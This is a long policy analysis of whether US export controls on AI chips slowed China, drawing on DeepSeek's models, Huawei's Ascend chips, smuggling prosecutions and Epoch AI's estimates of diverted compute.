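# Did Biden's AI chip controls on China work? The evidence from DeepSeek, smuggling and Huawei

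## What the controls restricted, and what their authors and critics claim

Between October 2022 and January 2025, President Joe Biden's administration cut China off from the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and from much of the machinery for making them. It used export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or require a government licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Biden's officials wanted to keep American AI ahead of China's, mainly because of its military and intelligence uses. Donald Trump, who returned to office on 20 January 2025, kept most of the rules, dropped one and later agreed to sell China better chips than Biden had allowed. Former officials and outside analysts disagree about whether the controls worked, partly because they disagree about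 what "worked" should mean.

### Why chips were the target

Companies train an AI model by passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its predictions improve. Nearly all of this work is multiplication. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip Nvidia sells, do many multiplications at once, but a single GPU would need centuries to train a leading model, so companies wire thousands of them together. These GPUs must constantly exchange results. Companies also need chips for inference, which means running the finished model for its users. "Compute" usually means the processing power available for both training and inference.

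A fast chip is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so every leading AI chip sits beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking layers of memory. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the Biden rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the speed of modern HBM at 3.35 terabytes a second, compared with 25 gigabytes a second for ordinary memory.

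Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they use, or the machines needed to produce them. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the leading chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them on contract. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung together had about nine-tenths of the HBM market in 2023. Chip factories buy their machines mostly from American, Japanese and Dutch firms, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells machines for EUV lithography, the most advanced method of printing circuits. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures Huawei's Ascend AI chips and has to do so without EUV.

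That last restriction is older than Biden's policy. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes how Trump's first administration pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's best machines out of China. The administration also put Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence to receive American technology. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Biden's team built on these measures, so some of the restrictions that hold Chinese chipmakers back today began under Trump.

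### A large lead and a small yard

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced the aim of the controls three weeks before the first rules came out. The United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) called that approach outdated for the best memory chips and logic chips (the kind that do the computing) and said America now needed "as large of a lead as possible".

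He soon paired this with a more reassuring phrase, "small yard, high fence". The yard is a short list of technologies with serious national security uses, and the fence is a strict ban on exporting them. Other trade continues. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) described the chip rules as covering "a narrow slice of technology" and rejected Beijing's term for them, a "technology blockade".

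The two ideas are compatible in theory, but they conflict in practice because a government that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to ban each new substitute for whatever it banned last time. Much of the history of the rules follows this pattern.

### Four rounds of rules

In October 2022, BIS began to require licences, which it would normally refuse, for selling China any chip that crossed limits on both processing power and the speed of its links to other chips (600 gigabytes a second). Nvidia's A100 and its new H100 crossed both. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted the ban in place before Chinese companies could stock up. BIS also restricted tools for Chinese factories making logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or finer. (These figures are names for manufacturing generations, and smaller means newer.) Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January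 2023 to add their own controls.

The rule restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia slowed the H100's links to other chips, left it otherwise powerful, and sold it legally in China as the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its best-known models on the H800. Nvidia adapted the A100 in the same way to make the A800.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed limit and banned both adapted chips. It instead judged a chip by its total processing power and its performance density, which is that power divided by the chip's area. The density measure catches small chips that are powerful for their size, which a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries and to the foreign sites of companies headquartered in China, because it worried about diversion, which means sending legally sold chips on to a buyer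 or country not allowed to have them.

One person told The Wire China that, for this round, the Commerce Department had proposed letting Nvidia keep selling something "basically equivalent" to the A800, but that the White House and three other agencies refused. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but enough memory speed to be good at inference. It remained legal for the rest of Biden's term, though Biden officials say they would eventually have banned it.

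BIS had concentrated on processors and paid too little attention to memory. In **December 2024**, it banned sales to China of HBM2E and later generations of HBM, at a time when Huawei's best AI chips still relied on HBM2E from Samsung. A toolmaker that could not ship a machine to China from an American factory could often ship the same machine from a factory abroad, so BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced tools, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. SMIC had also connected an advanced factory to an older one by a bridge with an automated track for silicon wafers, which meant that machines sold legally to the older plant could serve the advanced one. BIS told exporters to check for such connections and added 140 companies to the Entity List.

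In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and capped the number of advanced chips that about 120 of them could buy. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) had reported in December that the administration was particularly concerned about Southeast Asia and the Gulf. Officials feared both diversion and remote access, which means renting the use of chips in a data centre abroad without importing them. A separate rule required contract chipmakers to check their customers' identities more carefully, after news that TSMC might have unknowingly manufactured chips for Huawei.

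Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at BIS, told The Wire China that officials did their best with the information they had, and that the information kept changing. The memory ban came seven weeks before Biden left office, and the Diffusion Rule was not due to take effect until May 2025. Developments in Chinese AI during Biden's term are therefore evidence almost entirely about the first two rounds of controls.

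### What Trump changed

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The administration stops H20 sales by requiring licences that it intends to refuse |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department drops the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | Trump allows H20 sales again, in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump approves sales to China of the H200, a full-strength Nvidia chip |
| January 2026 | BIS sets conditions for H200 sales |

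The new policy's conditions include a volume cap of half what American customers buy and a 25 percent fee, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026). No H200 had reached China under the policy by late February 2026. BIS also lost at least 30 percent of its export policy and licensing staff in the months after Trump took office, which may have weakened its ability to administer any of these rules. The administration addressed remote access in a November 2026 rule.

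Biden's officials are therefore responsible for the H20s that China bought up to April 2025, and Trump's for any H20s and H200s that came later. Sullivan told the New York Times that the H200 decision was "nuts".

### The verdicts of the people who ran the policy

In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan said the controls were working for their intended purpose, a huge American advantage in compute, and called the difference between the two sides "night and day". That is a fairly narrow test, and he said that whether more compute turns into a lasting advantage in AI was "yet to be fully written". He also offered Beijing's complaints as proof that the rules are effective. That is weak evidence, since a government will also complain about rules that cost its companies money without slowing them much.

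Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, told The Wire China three and a half years after the first rules that they still work because China cannot make comparable chips, and that the controls help prevent it from doing so by keeping out the necessary machines. Chinese companies have to link larger numbers of worse chips, use worse software and pay more for power. But Estevez never expected a huge gap between Chinese and American AI. He judges the controls by whether they delay China and regards them as temporary, saying there is no point in having them once China can make something as good.

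Critics of the controls like to quote Gina Raimondo because she was commerce secretary, and so Estevez's superior. She firmly supported the controls in December 2023, when her remark gave Martin (2023) its title, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*. A year later she told the Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that the CHIPS and Science Act, a $53 billion programme for American chip manufacturing and research, "matters more than export controls" (Ward and Fitch, 2024, *Raimondo*).

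Estevez says Raimondo meant only that the controls have a time limit. *US Commerce Secretary* (van Gerven, 2025) gives this reading some support. It reports that she likened the controls to "speed bumps", which implies that they slow China down, and that she wanted America to win by running faster. But Ward and Fitch also report her view that the restrictions had not held back China's progress, and Estevez clearly thinks they had.

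### The critics, and the yard that kept growing

Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the framework has failed. He objects that officials did no cost-benefit analysis before October 2022 and still cannot say what the controls have slowed, while Chinese labs keep releasing better models. He also considers the 16/14-nanometre threshold arbitrary, because nobody in the industry thought of it as advanced in 2022, when the leading chipmakers were already at 7 and 5. His most concrete argument is that Chinese factories that cannot buy American machines have to try Chinese ones, which gives China's toolmakers the practice they lacked.

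Triolo also blames the controls for China's licensing of rare earths, which American missile and car manufacturers depend on. The timing doesn't support this. China answered the chip rules with fairly narrow curbs on gallium and germanium, and introduced the rare-earth licences in April 2025, the same week as Trump's global tariffs. Sullivan and Estevez both attribute the licences to the tariffs, although Estevez accepts that Beijing learned the method by watching Washington.

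The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, is just as harsh about the chip bans. Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* calls them largely a failure "since day one". ITIF argues that chip designers need worldwide sales to fund the next generation of research, and that customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will eventually buy from Huawei. But it praises Biden for getting Japan and the Netherlands to withhold their most advanced chipmaking machines, because it thinks the machines are easier to control than the chips. Triolo disagrees, and thinks the controls on chipmaking tools did some of the worst damage.

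*America's Technology Siege Is Working*, an Asia Society reply to Triolo, points out that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014. It argues that the controls did not create this ambition but did force Chinese firms to use inferior hardware when AI was growing fastest.

Triolo's broadest complaint is that the controls did not stay limited to a small set of technologies. In The New York Times' *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security made the related point that the administration wanted to change the geopolitics of technology without upsetting the world economy, and was falling short on both. Others wanted tighter rules. Three days after the December 2024 round, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China complained of "loopholes", in *Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control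 Rules* (2024).

Sullivan has answered the complaint twice. In October 2024, three months before the Diffusion Rule, he said that "the yard is small, and we're not looking to expand it needlessly", as quoted in Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan Reiterates De-Risking Instead of Decoupling Chinese Trade, Underscores Export Controls* (2024). The transcript, Brookings' *Jake Sullivan on the US International Economic Agenda* (2024), includes the four questions he said officials asked before any control: whether the technology is fundamental to national security, where America is ahead and where it is behind and exposed, whether rivals can get a substitute, and whether enough allies will join. The list omits the cost to American companies, which supports Triolo's case, though Estevez says BIS had its own checklist, which included the effect on industry.

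Sullivan gave the other answer in the summer of 2025, when the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution suggested to him that the justification for the controls had drifted from weapons, to advanced AI models, to the number of AI systems an economy can run. Sullivan replied that the purpose was still national security, but that generative AI "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard". He was accepting that the controls had expanded and defending the expansion. His defence is convincing for the October 2023 round, which mostly stopped China from buying nearly the same chips under another name, but less convincing for a rule that limited purchases by 120 countries.

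### Four things "worked" can mean

Sullivan is talking about compute, Estevez about delay, ITIF about sales. They could all be right. The evidence is easier to judge against four separate tests:

1. **Less compute reached China** than would have without the rules. Analysts often count in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute of a single H100, so that they can add up different chips. A fair count has to include smuggled chips and rented ones.
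2. **Chinese models fell further behind American ones.** The controls could succeed on compute and still fail here, because better engineering makes up for some missing chips. So does distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.
3. **China's chip industry grew no faster than it would have anyway.** Everyone agrees that it grew. The difficulty is to separate the push from Washington from the money that Beijing had been spending since 2014.
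4. **The cost to American firms was worth bearing.** Lost sales are fairly easy to estimate, but the value of a lead is not. Sullivan and Tal Feldman have argued, in a Foreign Affairs article that Brookings discusses, that much depends on whether AI is heading quickly for superintelligence, meaning systems far better than people at all mental work. If it is, a delay of even a year or two could justify a very large loss of revenue.

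## DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund and runs DeepSeek. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. A week later, as investors reacted to how little DeepSeek seemed to have spent on computing, Nvidia lost about $600 billion of its market value in one day.

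### What V3 and R1 cost

The $5.6 million figure that alarmed investors is the estimated training cost of V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek released in December 2024 and later used as the base for R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million chip-hours of training on H800s. Pre-training, the main phase, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of those hours and used 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training the model to handle long documents took another 119,000 hours, and post-training, the final phase, took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million. Pre-training took a little under two months on a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

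The engineers say that their cost figure for V3 excludes their earlier research and their experiments with designs and data, and therefore any runs that failed along the way, although the final run needed no restarts. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase price of the chips, which the engineers treated as rented. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers, almost 300 times the cost of the V3 run. Gregory Allen cites this estimate in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. By mid-2022 High-Flyer already owned more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s, and only four other Chinese companies had as many. V3 shows that a well-supplied laboratory can do its final training run cheaply, which is a much smaller claim than the one that alarmed investors.

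To make R1, DeepSeek gave V3 problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right, a method called reinforcement learning. The company published the cost of this training only in September 2025, when a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) appeared in the journal Nature. DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for 198 hours to make a prototype and for about 80 hours to make R1 itself, and it used another 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, not including the cost of V3. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 round of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 scored 75.7 percent.

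### A year of legal H800s

Nvidia could sell the H800 in China because it had slowed the chip's links, though the chip kept the H100's processing speed. According to Allen's CSIS account, officials hadn't foreseen this because they expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip within the limits. But Nvidia builds redundant parts and tiny electrical fuses into its chips so that a manufacturing defect doesn't have to ruin the whole chip. Nvidia blew certain fuses on finished A100s to reduce their link speed, which turned them into legal A800s. The H800 needed only minor re-engineering.

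Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but BIS didn't ban the A800 and H800 until October 2023. In the intervening year, Nvidia sold China more than $9 billion worth of products, though some were chips that few companies use for AI. Because the A800 and H800 were legal and nearly as good as the banned A100 and H100, there was hardly any demand for large-scale smuggling, according to The Information.

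### How DeepSeek worked around slow links

V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model. It has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but it divides most of them among many small sub-networks (the experts) and uses only 37 billion for any one token. This saves a great deal of multiplication. But the experts sit on different chips, which must keep sending tokens to one another and collecting the results, a task the H800 does badly. DeepSeek's engineers found that communication between servers would take about as long as the computing.

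DeepSeek's main remedy was a schedule it named DualPipe. In training, data passes forward through the model to produce a prediction, and then a correction passes backward. DualPipe pairs a forward batch with a backward one, so a chip can work on one while data for the other is in transit. As a result, the chips spend almost no time waiting for transfers.

The engineers also limited each token to at most four servers, because data moves between servers at only 50 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 between the eight H800s inside each one. A token crosses the slower network once for each server, and the faster links inside carry it to the chips that hold the experts it needs. Because those links are 3.2 times as fast, a token can reach an average of 3.2 experts per server, or about 13 in all, without extra delay, and V3 uses only eight. The engineers also stored much of the data in 8 bits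 per number instead of the usual 16, so there was half as much of it to move.

DeepSeek would have wanted some of these savings even without export controls. The rule slowed the links inside a server, but the network between servers is standard equipment that H100 owners also use.

### Did the controls fail, or did they help?

Critics concluded from V3 and R1 that the controls could not hold China back, and that they had made Chinese laboratories better by forcing them to be more efficient. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom Allen quotes, wrote that by limiting China's access to chips the US "has inadvertently spurred its innovation".

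Allen answers the first point by arguing that DeepSeek trained on H800 chips, which the United States had let Nvidia sell by mistake, and that BIS has since corrected the mistake. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim make the same argument in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They say that if BIS had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, whose computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's.

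This is right about V3, but it proves less than they suggest. In processing power alone, 2,048 H800s match about 13,700 H20s, and SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 30,000 H20s. An earlier ban on the H800 would have made V3 slower and more expensive to train, and might have delayed it by months, but it probably wouldn't have stopped a company with that many H20s. The Biden administration also created the gap in the rules itself, and took ten months to close it after officials had understood it. V3 is therefore fair evidence against the first version of the policy, though not much evidence about the second.

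The claim about efficiency is weaker. Lin and Heim point out that for 12 years better algorithms have halved the computing needed for a given result roughly every eight months, in America as much as in China. They add that if scarcity were good for research, the leading AI companies would be start-ups with hardly any chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so a company with more chips can use those methods to train a larger model or run more experiments. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had 200,000 H100s when Allen wrote, about a hundred times as many chips as the V3 cluster. American companies gain less from DeepSeek's techniques for coping with slow links between chips, because their links are faster, but they gain more in absolute terms from its general savings in computing. The controls clearly influenced what DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but that doesn't mean they left the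 company better off.

Liang himself thought the opposite, saying in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Allen also reports him saying that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing for the same results, and attributes this to using H800s. That explanation doesn't fit V3 well, because its engineers hid nearly all of the communication delay. But other evidence also suggests a chip shortage. When R1 became popular, DeepSeek had outages and stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks DeepSeek more likely had too few chips to serve everyone.

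### Which chips did DeepSeek really have?

All of this assumes that DeepSeek told the truth about its hardware. If it had used H100s, it would have had good reason to hide them, because American law never allowed anyone to sell them to China. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, claimed that DeepSeek and its parent had at least 10,000 H100s among some 50,000 chips of that generation. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s.

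In June 2025 American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s that it had obtained after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to the Reuters report in CTV News. In the supplement to its Nature paper, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it also owned A100s, which it had used for early experiments with a smaller model. High-Flyer had bought its A100s before the ban, so this was not an admission of wrongdoing.

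The best evidence for DeepSeek's account of V3 is the model's engineering. The analyst Ben Thompson noted that many of its methods make most sense on chips with slow links, and a company with plenty of H100s would have had little reason to go to so much trouble. V3 was therefore probably trained on H800s. But the engineering doesn't show what other chips DeepSeek owned, or which ones it used for the experiments that the $5.6 million figure excludes.

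### V4 and the move towards Huawei

V3 and R1 are evidence only about the first version of the rules. DeepSeek's next major model, V4, is better evidence about the second version, because it came out in April 2026, two and a half years after the ban on the H800.

The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Much of the engineering again goes into saving computation. When working with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as many calculations per token as the previous version, V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that the model trailed the best models in reasoning by about three to six months.

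The computing needed for pre-training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of training tokens. By that rough measure, V4-Pro took about three times as much as V3, released sixteen months earlier. The research group Epoch AI, quoted by CSIS, had estimated that the computing resources behind AI were growing 4.6-fold a year, or more than sevenfold over sixteen months. The comparison ignores experiments and later training stages, and DeepSeek was short of money as well as chips. Still, slower growth is what one would expect if the controls were holding the company back.

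It is less clear which chips DeepSeek trained V4 on. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors. *DeepSeek V4*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, concludes that the company still trained the model on Nvidia chips and adapted it to run on Huawei's. ChinaTalk is probably right. DeepSeek's paper describes tests of a technique for overlapping communication with computing on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but the speed-ups it reports are for inference. In November 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) described full training on Ascend as a possible next step in a partnership that had so far covered inference.

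If DeepSeek did use Nvidia chips, it may have obtained them illegally. Some reports alleged that it had trained V4 on thousands of Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation, which smugglers had dismantled in third countries and carried into China. Nvidia said that it had seen no evidence of this and that "such smuggling seems farfetched", according to TechCentral.ie. A senior Trump administration official also told Reuters that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's most advanced chips, but Reuters could not find out where the official got this information, and there is no public proof of either allegation.

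V4 was also late. The Chinese news site 36Kr, which ChinaTalk translates, attributes the delay partly to moving DeepSeek's training software from Nvidia to Ascend and partly to disagreements inside the company. It also reports a "relatively serious" training failure in mid-2025. DeepSeek put off work on images and other media because it lacked computing power and cash, and it lost important researchers to rivals. ChinaTalk adds that DeepSeek was under more pressure than other Chinese laboratories to prove that domestic chips work. The controls are therefore only one cause of the delay, though without them DeepSeek would have had much less reason to switch to Ascend.

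DeepSeek gave the clearest sign of a shortage in a footnote to its V4 announcement. It told customers that "constraints on high-end compute" limited how much of V4-Pro it could serve, and that prices should fall once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume. This is better evidence than Liang's interviews, because a company has no commercial reason to tell its customers that it can't meet demand.

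DeepSeek and Huawei have since moved closer together. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to carry out post-training on V4, the shorter stage that follows pre-training (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Chinese chipmakers do well at inference but still struggle with training, which is harder (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that by December DeepSeek had published the code it uses to serve a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis's Shan and Patel (2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*) write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

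### The gap between Chinese and American models

The controls haven't opened a wide gap between American and Chinese models, whatever they have done to DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months on average. Other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is nearly the same comparison, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. For cybersecurity, it put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public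 sale.

These figures come from different tests, so they don't prove that the gap is shrinking. But they give no sign that it has grown, and Lin and Heim had argued in 2025 that the controls needed time to take effect. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped for the "large" lead that Sullivan promised in 2022.

The controls may still have had an effect. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, and Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, so a laboratory's distance from the frontier clearly depends on more than export rules. No one knows how close China would be without the controls. Allen thinks it "entirely possible" that China would already be ahead. That is a guess, but Chinese companies were spending nearly as much as American ones on data centres before the controls began.

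Distillation can also narrow the gap, because it lets a company get some of the benefit of a rival's chips without owning them. In January 2025 OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". Allen finds the evidence "quite strong", mainly because early DeepSeek models often said they were ChatGPT when users asked what they were. But the web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model could learn to give that answer from it.

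DeepSeek told the Nature referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that V3's web data would have included some AI-generated text. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall, said he couldn't be completely sure R1 hadn't copied, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without copying, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Distillation is therefore a plausible but unproven part of the explanation for DeepSeek's success, and it may not be needed to explain R1's reasoning.

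*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. In mid-2025 Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia. The gap in months therefore mostly measures what Chinese engineers can do with American chips, including those they bought legally before a ban and any they obtained despite one. If DeepSeek trains V5 on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, as Li reports it plans to, that model will be a much better test of what DeepSeek can do without American chips.

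## Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies get around the controls mainly through chip smuggling, which breaks American law, and renting computing power abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Better enforcement could have reduced smuggling, but it could not have stopped legal renting.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. One of them, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded Supermicro, an American server maker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending that it would use them itself.

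Prosecutors allege that huge quantities of this equipment went to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a firm figure. They also say the conspirators set out thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse to fool the manufacturer's auditors, and later used some of them to try to fool Commerce Department inspectors.

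Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 in a scheme to divert AI servers to China (Freifeld 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how much of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

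In another case, the Justice Department alleges that three people started conspiring in May 2023 to send servers to China through Thailand. Nvidia could still legally sell the H800 to China at the time, and BIS didn't ban it until five months later.

### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's testimony

The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. The research group C4ADS (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports, and says that its owners may have ties to China. Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs among these imports up to November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which cites these figures, treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted, but the shortfall doesn't prove that they went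 to China.

American officials acted slowly. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. Nvidia says it stopped voluntarily and never received a formal warning. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its investigation after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, about eighteen months after asking for the records. That date comes from *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group of where the controls might go next.

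Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had for years said he was certain that nobody was diverting its chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. In a prepared statement to two House committees on 1 December 2026, he said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat at the closed interview, said that by the end of the day Huang had accepted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there.

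Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. He did not accuse Megaspeed in either admission.

On 6 December Attorney General Todd Blanche said in an interview that the Justice Department had no evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia, and that Nvidia had helped its investigations of other companies (ABC News, *Blanche*, 2026). But the department never formally investigated Huang, according to Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026). Blanche relied on the investigations of Supermicro and Megaspeed, in which Nvidia was a witness and not a target. Investigators did have documents and interviews from Nvidia, but the lack of evidence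 means less because they weren't looking directly for crimes by Huang or Nvidia.

### How Epoch AI reaches 660,000

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate starts with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The second figure is larger because many of the chips are B200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and each B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents, the Megaspeed case for 111,000, and the other ten for about 30,000.

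Epoch AI then reduces the alleged totals, because some of these allegations may be false and some of the chips may not have reached China. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also assumes about 80 percent of what the reports allege is accurate.

To account for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have found about a quarter of all smuggling, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent (one of its footnotes gives 10 to 60 percent). It bases this partly on detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. These are reasonable comparisons, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

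A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this number. Using the middle of each range, the alleged 282,000 shrinks to about 150,000 H100-equivalents that probably did reach China. Dividing that by the detection rate gives the total:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.5 million |
| 25 percent | 610,000 |
| 60 percent | 250,000 |
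| 80 percent | 190,000 |

Epoch AI instead runs a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number. Its median estimate from the diversion cases is 530,000, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because the detection rate is uncertain.

Epoch AI also estimates smuggling from sales in China's grey market, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The range for sellers is in line with newspaper investigations, which found between 70 and 100. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

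The final estimate combines the two methods, with more weight on the diversion cases. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China, and the top of the range would be more than half. The agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring, because ranges this wide were unlikely to disagree and some of the same cases appear in both.

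### Other estimates and the customs records

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had already estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about a tenth of the training compute China acquired that year. CNAS also found 132 Chinese online listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it calls this data "patchy and likely unreliable".

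Epoch AI's figure for 2024 is similar, at 169,000 chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The three estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's work and ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure for 2024. They also depend heavily on which cases become public. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro indictment appeared.

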